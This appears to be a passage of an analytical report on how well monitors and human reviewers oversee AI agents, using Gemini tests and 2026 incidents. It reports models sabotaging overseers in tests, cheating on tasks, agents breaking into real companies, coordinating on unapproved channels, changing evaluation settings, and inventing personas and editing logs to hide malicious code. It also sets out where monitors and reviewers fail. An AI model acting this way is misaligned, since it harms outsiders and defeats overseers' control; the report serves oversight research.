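Detection also depends on how the developer combines the monitors. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. A majority rule ignores an alarm that only one monitor raises. Acting on every alarm avoids this but leads to more false alarms.

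Even a monitor and a person can miss the same unsafe actions. Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. Its monitor blocked 937 of these commands. The testers blocked 143, including only 6 of the 116 that the monitor let through. The testers therefore caught about 5 per cent of the monitor's misses, compared with 15 per cent of the commands it blocked. People and AI models have very different training, so the overlap probably arose because some commands were harder to recognise as dangerous.

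Monitors may also miss the same task because they lack the same information. Two monitors that see only a delete command can't determine what the folder contains, even if they were trained differently. Giving monitors different evidence may reduce their shared misses more than using different models would. Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from its monitor, partly so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and describes this monitor as complementary to one that reads the reasoning.

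## What human reviewers add and where they fail

A person can oversee an agent by approving or refusing an action before the agent takes it, by reading a transcript that a monitor has flagged, or by deciding whether the company may deploy the model. Google's framework requires only the deployment decision, and only for models that have reached one of its levels. Google DeepMind's model releases also need approval from the Launch Review forum, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026).

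The framework mentions review of flagged transcripts only indirectly, by listing escalation among its optional safeguards. It has no rule about a person approving individual actions. Some Google products include this kind of approval. Chrome's agent, for example, should pause for the user to confirm before it makes a purchase.

The people in these roles know different things. A reviewer at Google may recognise an attack that a Chrome user might miss, but can only guess what the user wanted to buy. Members of a governance body may never read a transcript, so they depend on figures showing how well the monitors and reviewers perform.

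### From alert to finding

Suppose a reviewer receives the alert about the deleted family films. He sees the delete command, the monitor's score of 82 and its short explanation, but to judge them he also needs the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. Google DeepMind's prototype also assigns each flagged event a category from a taxonomy of threats. Shah and Flynn say this work builds on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against computer systems. The category makes similar cases easier to find, but it describes the event as a step in an attack, and most flagged events are not part of one.

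The reviewer then has to reach a finding and choose a response. For the films, the options might look like this:

| Finding | What would support it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | The user had told the agent to delete that folder | Dismiss the alert |
| Mistake or overreach | The agent never opened the videos or asked about them | Restore the files if possible and restrict what the agent can delete |
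| Hostile instruction | A web page the agent read contains an order to delete videos | Stop the agent and look for others that read the page |
| Misalignment | The folder held evidence against the agent, and the model deletes such folders more often than others | Stop the agent and report the model to someone who can suspend it |

One transcript may be enough for any of these findings except misalignment, which takes repeated tests to establish. A reviewer with a long queue has no time to run them, so he is likely to label a real case of misalignment a mistake and close the alert. If ten reviewers each do this once, nobody will see the pattern unless someone later compares the closed alerts, so they are worth keeping.

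Google DeepMind has disclosed little about how its reviewers work. Shah and Flynn write that the prototype escalates findings for human review, but they don't say how many reviewers there are, how they are trained or how long they spend on an alert. The framework sets no deadline for reviewers, although the control roadmap sets a 24-hour target.

It is also unclear whether reviewers can stop an agent on their own authority. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) describes a plan to cut off an agent's access quickly when the monitoring system flags it. If software does this without waiting for a person, the reviewer only decides whether to restore access. A slow review then delays useful work, which is usually better than leaving a dangerous agent running.

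### 841 hours of reading

The hypothetical monitor that read a million tasks raised 10,089 alerts, of which 90 were genuine. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 841 hours. That is roughly a month's work for five people, or more than nine hours of review for each genuine alert. Shah and Flynn don't give the number of alerts that Google DeepMind's prototype raised.

Five minutes per alert may be too little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the supplied checks did not detect. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code, and reading a transcript is a different task, but at 10.8 minutes per alert, the review would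 take about 1,816 hours.

A company can shorten the queue by having people read only the most severe alerts. At five minutes each, the 1,000 or so conversations that OpenAI's staff reviewed would take only 83 hours. But then nobody reads a serious case that the monitor has ranked too low. One user's folder of films may look minor next to a company's database, and a subtle fault in a program may look trivial until the program fails.

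Another option is to run a second automated check on the alerts. If it dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the genuine alerts, people have about 581 alerts to read, which takes 48 hours. But the check would also dismiss nine genuine alerts, so the system would catch 81 of the 100 unsafe tasks instead of 90. Reviewers could find those nine only by looking through the alerts that the second check had dismissed.

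Sampling misses most of the genuine alerts. Reviewing a random tenth of all alerts takes 84 hours and finds about nine of the 90 genuine ones. That is unlikely to help the woman who lost her films, but it works reasonably well for finding recurring faults. If one fault causes 20 alerts, a one-in-ten sample has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A sensible company would probably read every severe alert and sample the rest.

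All of these figures assume that a reviewer recognises an unsafe action when he sees one. Another problem is that a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.1 per cent of the time, so his accuracy would look excellent in a report even though he had found no unsafe actions.

### How people answer an agent's requests

Most of the recent evidence on human oversight of agents concerns permission requests, where the agent stops until a person approves or refuses an action. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and by August the figure was 97 per cent. These rates prove little by themselves, because nearly all the requests may have deserved approval. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, which is more telling because it shows they were willing to refuse when the agent asked about something they cared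 about and could understand.

Anthropic's test with paid testers avoids this ambiguity because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic had a product to promote, since it was replacing these requests with its automated monitor. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so people guarding their own files might do better. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about the study on his blog, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that the monitor had misses too.

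Researchers outside the company have found similar results. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent approved by default and 33.6 per cent had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own care, so actual reviewing may be less careful than these figures suggest. However, 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, where care matters most.

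Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found almost no connection between how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and how carefully they reviewed its requests for permission. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who were not (70 per cent against 43 per cent). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

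Reviewers fail partly out of habit and partly because some requests are impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

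In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each and allowed 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. Twelve of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

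Some of this overreach may have been welcome. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. Twelve of them also allowed the agent to read the user's private messages, which seems less likely to have been welcome.

Yan's other results suggest that asking users less often won't fix the problem by itself. In one version, a model handled the eight safest-looking actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. Participants still allowed 46 per cent of those seven. In another version, participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Participants felt in control in every version, so users' reports of feeling in control are a poor measure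 of their actual control.

### Agreeing with the machine

A reviewer who reads flagged transcripts has more time than someone clicking through requests, but also sees a machine's opinion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such an opinion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

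When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. Expertise helped, but experts still accepted many of the wrong suggestions. The study measured trust in a simulated product, so the size of the effect may differ in a real clinic.

Other clinicians have resisted bad advice better. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and followed it more when it was correct. The dermatologists were working with the kind of images they know best. A reviewer of agents would need similar familiarity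 with the software an agent is changing, which is hard to guarantee if one team reviews agents from across a company.

In the queue of 10,089 alerts, automation bias would lead reviewers to treat harmless tasks as dangerous. That seems unlikely to last, because a reviewer who sees more than a hundred false alarms for every genuine alert will soon stop trusting the monitor. The bias is more dangerous after a second check has labelled some alerts "probably harmless". A reviewer who accepts the label will repeat the check's mistakes, and the company will believe that two independent judgements agreed.

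### Looking for something that is rarely there

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even without a machine's assessment to influence them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Later experiments found the same pattern in professional radiologists and airport security staff.

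In the invented queue, 0.9 per cent of the alerts are genuine, which is close to the rarest condition in that experiment. If reviewers also missed 30 per cent of the genuine alerts, they would dismiss 27 of the 90. The monitor would have flagged 90 of the 100 unsafe tasks, but the reviewers would confirm only 63.

The 30 per cent is only a rough guide, because finding a shape in an image is not much like judging an agent's intentions. But the causes seem likely to carry over. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account in which people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. Both are natural responses to a long run of false alarms.

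Their review of earlier work also found that in some tasks, such as spotting road hazards or abnormal blood cells, the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Constant confirmation that nothing was there seems to have made them more reluctant to report a target. People who review alerts rarely get such confirmation, so they may suffer less from the effect, but they also rarely find out what they have missed.

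### What improves review

As one remedy, airport screening systems already project images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tell screeners immediately when they catch one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the principle in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers scattered extra displays with known targets among the real ones, the students found more of the real targets, with almost no increase in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that this worked by making targets seem more common, and that it helped mainly with targets resembling the planted ones.

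Planting obvious data thefts among the alerts would therefore probably not help reviewers notice an AI agent's careless deletion. The planted cases have to include careless deletions, subtle code faults and any other behavior the company is worried about. They would also reveal reviewers who dismiss every alert.

The obvious alternative to planting cases is to have two people read every case, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either method. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than double screening. Becker and colleagues note that some experiments found a benefit from double reading and others did not. Reviewer time may decide the matter, since a second reader for all 10,089 alerts would add another 841 hours, while planting one case for every 20 real alerts would add about 42.

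Automation bias has easier remedies. In a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, participants who made up their own minds first were less easily misled. An alert system could encourage this by showing the user's request and the agent's actions before the monitor's explanation. This would slow the reviewer a little, since the explanation often points to the right step. Simple warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI system's bias.

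Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that people also review better when they have something concrete to check. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files. A request that showed the films' names and "no backup found" would give a user much more information than a delete command does.

Reviewers' vigilance seems to fade quickly once an agent appears to be working well. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Participants improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, although practice may explain part of the improvement. Their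 confidence was a poor warning of failure, because they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79 per cent of their failed solutions.

People can still improve an agent's results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which a person and an agent working together outperformed the agent alone. The people steered the work and supplied context, which is a better use of their time than approving a stream of commands.

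## What tests and incidents show about Gemini agents and their oversight

The more often agents misbehave, the more a monitor has to catch. Published rates of misbehaviour for Gemini models range from 0.2 to 62.8 per cent, partly because the models differ and partly because the testers counted different things and built very different situations.

### Testing whether Gemini would sabotage its overseers

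In May 2026, Google DeepMind published two sets of tests for whether Gemini models would undermine the safeguards meant to oversee them. These tests measure what a model tends to do when it has the chance, unlike the stealth and situational awareness challenges, which measure what it is able to do.

For one set of tests, Google DeepMind built Gram, a system in which an automated auditor simulates a workplace from a short description of a situation. A Gemini agent then works there over many steps. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the auditor tried to bring out bad behaviour.

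The researchers traced most of this sabotage to two tendencies. Sometimes a model played a role that the scenario seemed to suggest. At other times it pursued its goal so hard that it ignored unstated limits, much like the agent that deleted the family films. The researchers suspect that the two tendencies have different causes. If so, training might fix one but not the other.

Small changes to a scenario's wording can greatly change how often a model commits sabotage. In one scenario, a Gemini model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and it committed sabotage in 6.2 per cent of runs. A second AI system then varied the wording to find out which parts affected the rate. The rate fell to 0.2 per cent without a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the learned numbers it runs on). Removing phrases that described the model as "a powerful agentic AI" in a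 "sandboxed environment" also reduced sabotage.

One of the researchers argued that behaviour this sensitive to wording is in effect a form of misalignment, because nobody can keep every such phrase out of real work. Another reading is that the model was acting out a familiar science-fiction plot and that the 6.2 per cent is an artefact of the test. The researcher's view seems right for an office agent, which may well come across an email about plans to replace it.

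Reasoning about scheming was notably more common in the Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. The same researcher attributed this to a mix of greater ability, weaker alignment and more willingness to play along, but without good evidence of how much each contributed. The finding is somewhat reassuring for anyone relying on a monitor of written reasoning, since the models were at least writing such thoughts down.

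The other set of tests is based on honeypots, decoys that security staff use to lure and detect attackers. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.0 Pro and 3.0 Flash coding tasks in the software its alignment researchers use. Each task included an opportunity that a misaligned model might want to take but an aligned one would have no reason to. In one task, the model reviewed a series of code changes that included an upgrade to the system for detecting scheming. A misaligned model that understood this would have a motive to find an excuse to reverse the upgrade.

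The testers didn't plant any weaknesses in the code, but in some runs they gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, or encouraged it to think harder about its own situation. Google DeepMind concluded that current Gemini models don't appear to be coherently misaligned, but that prompts can push them into sophisticated scheming. It also concluded that their overeagerness creates real risks when they work on their own, which fits the findings of its study of a million coding tasks.

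Honeypots in real code are slow to build, so they cover few situations, but unprompted misbehavior in one is strong evidence against a model. Gram can generate many more situations, though some of them seem fictional. A developer needs both, because a model that rarely misbehaves in Gram could still have a dangerous habit in real code, and good behavior in a handful of honeypots is weak evidence about the rest of an agent's work.

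### Why one test gives 3 per cent and another 63

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on tasks, based on 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
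| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures aren't comparable to Gram's, because cheating is a much broader category than sabotage. An agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes has cheated, but it hasn't tampered with any safeguards. The 62.8 per cent figure means that a reviewer couldn't rely on Gemini 3.8 Flash's report that a job was finished, but it doesn't mean that the model would sabotage its overseers most of the time.

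In the report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind groups cheating and overreach with specification gaming, in which a model follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. A single rate for the whole group would combine cases where an agent exploits a badly written test with cases where it destroys a user's files.

Testers look for situations in which a model might misbehave, because routine tasks would teach them very little. An agent that cheats in 8 per cent of these scenarios will probably cheat less often in ordinary work. The difference matters to reviewers because the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common unsafe tasks are. The hypothetical monitor that was right in 0.9 per cent of its alerts would be right in about 89 per cent of them if 8 per cent of tasks were unsafe.

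Very different patterns of cheating can also produce the same average over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon would score 8 per cent if it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in about one run in twelve in every scenario. Google could address the first pattern by closely watching two kinds of task, but the second would require monitoring all of them.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. If both models faced the same 25 scenarios, differences in the tasks can't explain the gap. A monitoring system with enough reviewers for Gemini 4 Neon could have too few for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a developer that replaces the model inside an agent should measure the cheating rate again, even if the agent's tools and tasks stay the same.

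A model's suspicion that it is being tested can raise or lower its rate of misbehaviour. In Gram, Gemini sometimes correctly recognised that a scenario was an evaluation. This usually made it behave better but occasionally made it behave worse, for instance because it decided that the scenario was testing its skill at deception and that it ought to pass. The net effect would depend heavily on which scenarios the testers chose, so there is no simple way to correct for it.

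It is hard to measure how often models suspect they are being tested. AISI ran similar sabotage tests on Anthropic's Claude models and found much more awareness of being tested. In part of this work, it showed a model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the test. Google DeepMind didn't try this. One of its researchers expected that the method would give higher numbers for Gemini too, but regarded them as an upper limit, because a test is easier to spot when the model is told that one of the two transcripts is a test. The researcher also thought that Google DeepMind's tests were more convincing because they used its own unaltered code, and that Claude models were more alert to tests than Gemini models.

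Agents seem particularly likely to break rules in tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent in such a test has hacking skills, instructions to break into something, and a goal that may be very hard to reach. The most serious incidents of 2026 began in these tests.

### Gemini in three companies' systems

In May 2026, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies while Irregular, an outside testing firm, was evaluating its cyber abilities. In the "capture the flag" exercise, the model had to retrieve information from software run by a fictional company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and that the test environment had internet access Irregular had not intended. Gemini guessed a password in one case and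 found publicly available login details in the other two.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told The Verge that the model had entered websites "it thought were part of the test" and had stopped in all three cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and did not disclose it because it did not regard it as misalignment. Adkins added that her team had contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

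Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal approached it about them. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the firm had notified all the laboratories concerned in late July. That notice came about two months after the break-ins, and the public heard roughly seven weeks later. Irregular or Google may have known earlier, so neither interval is necessarily the time it took to detect the break-ins. But the delay in telling the public was a choice, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised Google in its headline for keeping quiet for months.

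Google's justification for its silence relies heavily on the cause of the incident. But a company whose system an AI agent has entered needs to check what the agent saw and change its passwords, whether the agent was malicious or confused. Either way, other developers using the same testing firm also needed to know about the open connection. Geller (2026) noted in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* that the same defects in the testing environment had also affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

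It isn't clear that Google's framework would have called for a monitor during this test, even for a model that had reached the framework's stealth level. The provisions on misalignment cover internal and external deployments, and a contractor's test before release is arguably neither. Yet tests like these help a developer find out whether a model is dangerous. During the test, nobody knows the answer, and the agent already has the tools and a reason to use them.

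### Two cases from July

OpenAI's agents did more damage. In July, during a cyber evaluation, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

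AISI's case also dates from July, although the institute disclosed it in August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

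On those figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are imperfect measures of either model's tendencies. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs influenced one another. AISI also misworded the task in some runs, which made it appear impossible to complete within the rules, although agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

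AISI's case differs from the others because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them broke out of the test environment. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

At AISI, general security monitoring raised the first alert on the morning of 28 July, when it flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, so the response came up to three days after the first of those actions, although it was excellent by the usual measure of time to response.

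No monitor was reading the agents' transcripts while they worked. AISI acknowledges that a system built for this could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The transcripts would probably have given such a system plenty of evidence. AISI reports that the agent considered taking on a fresh identity after someone challenged its code, and that it reasoned that other AI systems might pick up its hidden instructions, so at least some of its planning must have been visible afterwards. Written reasoning also tends to be most informative for long, complicated tasks like this deception.

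People outside AISI also stopped some of the harm. A maintainer of the software project refused the code despite pressure from the invented supporters, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure environment. They did much better than the users who approve an agent's requests almost automatically. One likely reason is that maintainers expect bad code from strangers, know their project well and suffer the consequences if they accept bad code. AISI still thought harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because human vigilance prevented it rather than a technical barrier.

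After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed records of more than 141,000 past cyber evaluation runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Those tests had also involved Irregular and an unintended internet connection. Anthropic might have taken much longer to look without OpenAI's announcement.

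Google may have learned of its incidents through the same chain of events. If so, the May break-ins at three companies came to light because a different company's agents attacked a fourth one in July. The timing fits, since Irregular sent its notice in late July, OpenAI had made its disclosure on 21 July, and Anthropic's followed by the 30th. But this is a guess, because Sabin's account doesn't establish who noticed the Gemini cases first.

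The public learned about OpenAI's incidents in stages. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe further episodes whose details became public only in September. In one, agents under evaluation had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and in another they had attacked a software repository. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a related event on 19 July, when five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An agent that can change the settings of its own evaluation can also make the results unreliable as evidence for the developer.

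The incidents led to changes. Irregular told Sabin that it had fixed all known problems on its side. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and searched about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its testing, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

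AISI has also used simulations, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on shared software in them more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Simulation is a much safer way to learn the same thing because there are no real maintainers to deceive, but models may again realise they are in a test.

### Whether detection has fallen behind

After these incidents, AI laboratories moved quickly to lock down their test environments. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that this leaves a gap. She contends that people can't contain or control what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do.

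The AISI case supports her point about timing. Detection took up to three days and containment took an hour, so faster containment would have made almost no difference. In Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting incidents only after the fact "will not be enough". He wanted real-time oversight, which AISI has since introduced.

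In Irregular's tests, however, containment failed first. The models were not supposed to have internet access, and if the barrier had worked there would have been nothing to detect. That is a reasonable argument for spending any additional money on better barriers, the opposite of Verma's conclusion. But the barrier failed silently. A source told Axios that Irregular and the laboratories had different ideas of how the tests would run, and such a misunderstanding can last for months unless somebody checks what the agents are reaching.

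Such a check would not have needed advanced technology. These tests went unwatched more because nobody had decided to watch them than because a method was lacking. When Anthropic later searched a much larger body of transcripts, it began with a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. In a test meant to be offline, the same scan could run continuously and stop an agent at its first outside connection.

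To catch the mistake, a monitor would have needed information about which addresses belonged to the exercise. Checking only whether the agent was hacking would not have helped, because hacking was the assignment, and Gemini's transcript would have shown it attacking a company with the right name, as instructed.

So the incidents support a modest version of Verma's claim, that developers gave agents new abilities before arranging for anyone to watch them. They don't show that the agents had become too clever for monitors to catch. AISI's experiments on written reasoning are better evidence for that stronger claim. Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they exclude any agent that hid its actions well enough to avoid detection.

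The retrospective searches reduce that worry a little. Anthropic's large scan found the four known incidents again, one more than the company had first announced, and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but the staff already knew what they looked like. A scan that starts from signs of internet access would also miss misbehaviour that stayed inside the test environment.

The Institute for Security and Technology made a related argument earlier in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before using it more widely as an agent within the company, yet the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that tests before deployment are necessary but can't be the main basis for control. It would put more weight on staged release,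 live data about what agents are doing, and permission that has to be renewed. Of these cases, this one provides the most favourable evidence for monitoring, because monitored use revealed behaviour that a day of testing had not.

The institute has also proposed a scale of warning levels. *AI Loss of Control Risk* places isolated incidents in real use at level 2 and consistent patterns across several deployments at level 3, while level 4 includes measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. The 2026 cases are hard to place on this scale. They happened in tests, which would suggest a low level, but they affected real companies, and after someone challenged AISI's agent, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. A scale based on deployment may give too little weight to tests with a live internet connection.

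### What it means that Gemini stopped

Google's best reply is that its model stopped by itself. Sabin reports that it stopped as soon as it detected that it had reached a real company, and Adkins considers that it "acted appropriately". This counts in the model's favour compared with the other cases. The agent in AISI's test looked for ways around real people who resisted it, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on a real company.

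It also makes Google's description of the episode plausible. A human security tester given the wrong address by a client might break into the wrong company in good faith. Stopping on discovering the mistake is what one would hope for. Adkins said that the incidents showed the importance of teaching powerful models "to behave responsibly" (i24NEWS, *Google Says Gemini Accessed External Companies' Systems During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

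But three stops are very little evidence about how a model will behave in general. A model that carried on in 63 per cent of such cases would still have about a one in twenty chance of stopping all three times. The three cases also shared the same flawed set-up, so they are even weaker evidence than three unrelated cases would be. And the model stopped only after it had entered the system. A more careful agent would have checked who owned the system before trying to enter it, especially once it noticed that it could reach the open internet.

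Gemini stopped only because it understood that the companies were not part of the exercise. If it had kept believing they were, the same good intentions would have led it to go further. Good intentions would also do little to restrain an agent that has learned to treat its surroundings as a test, because it might conclude that a real company was part of the test. Gram found that Gemini sometimes treats its surroundings this way.

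None of this is evidence that oversight worked, because the model's own behavior, not monitoring, ended the break-ins. Sabin's *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like OpenAI's. On that view, a model's own restraint is indispensable, and Google can fairly claim some of it for Gemini. But the companies got no warning. A human tester who had broken into the wrong company would be expected to stop and then tell someone, and an agent trained to do both would have alerted Irregular and Google in May.

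## How monitoring evidence enters the decision to deploy

To justify deploying a model that might evade oversight, Google can either argue that its safeguards, such as a monitor, reduce the risk enough or judge that the model is very unlikely to misbehave. The framework sets no minimum recall for the monitor in the first case and no minimum amount of testing in the second.

### The acceptance rule

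Staff first test the model against the capability levels. The result determines what Google has to conclude about misalignment before it deploys the model:

| Level reached | What Google must conclude | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing more, because the risk counts as acceptable | Not required |
| Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Safeguards have made the risk of significant harm acceptable, or the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would cause it | Not required |
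| A machine learning research CCL | Safeguards have made the risk of severe harm acceptable | Required |

For a model at either kind of level, Google must also judge that the model is adequately protected against theft. A governance body must then find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model or puts it to high-risk use internally.

The TCL is the only level at which Google can choose to rely on a model's good tendencies alone. At a research CCL, it may count them in the model's favour, but they aren't enough by themselves. This difference makes sense because a very capable model is better at recognising a test and behaving well in it.

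Suppose a team at Google wants to use an agent on the software that controls access to its servers. If Google relies on safeguards, the residual risk assessment might describe the monitor, its coverage and recall, and what engineers do with its alerts. If Google relies on the model's tendencies, it needs results like those in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, which tested whether models would weaken the system monitoring them when given the chance. In that case, the governance body could approve the agent without a monitor.

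Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". It has some reason to leave out a fixed recall figure, since an agent that can change server permissions needs a better monitor than one that drafts test cases. But Google could set a different minimum for each kind of work. Without these minimums, an outsider who learned that the governance body had accepted a recall of 60 per cent couldn't tell whether that was normal or an exception.

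The rule exempts further development, so Google can keep training and testing a model at any level without reaching either conclusion about misalignment, although the condition on theft still applies. Some exemption is necessary, because staff can't study or correct a model they aren't allowed to run. However, agents also run commands during training and testing, and the worst incidents of 2026 happened in tests.

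### What a recall figure would add

Suppose agents carry out ten million high-risk tasks a year, and the model attempts sabotage in one task per million. A monitor with 99 per cent coverage and 90 per cent recall would catch about 89 per cent of the ten attempts and miss about one. If the model attempted sabotage ten times as often, the same monitor would miss about 11 of the 100 attempts. The governance body therefore needs some idea of how often the model is likely to attempt sabotage, even when it relies on the monitor.

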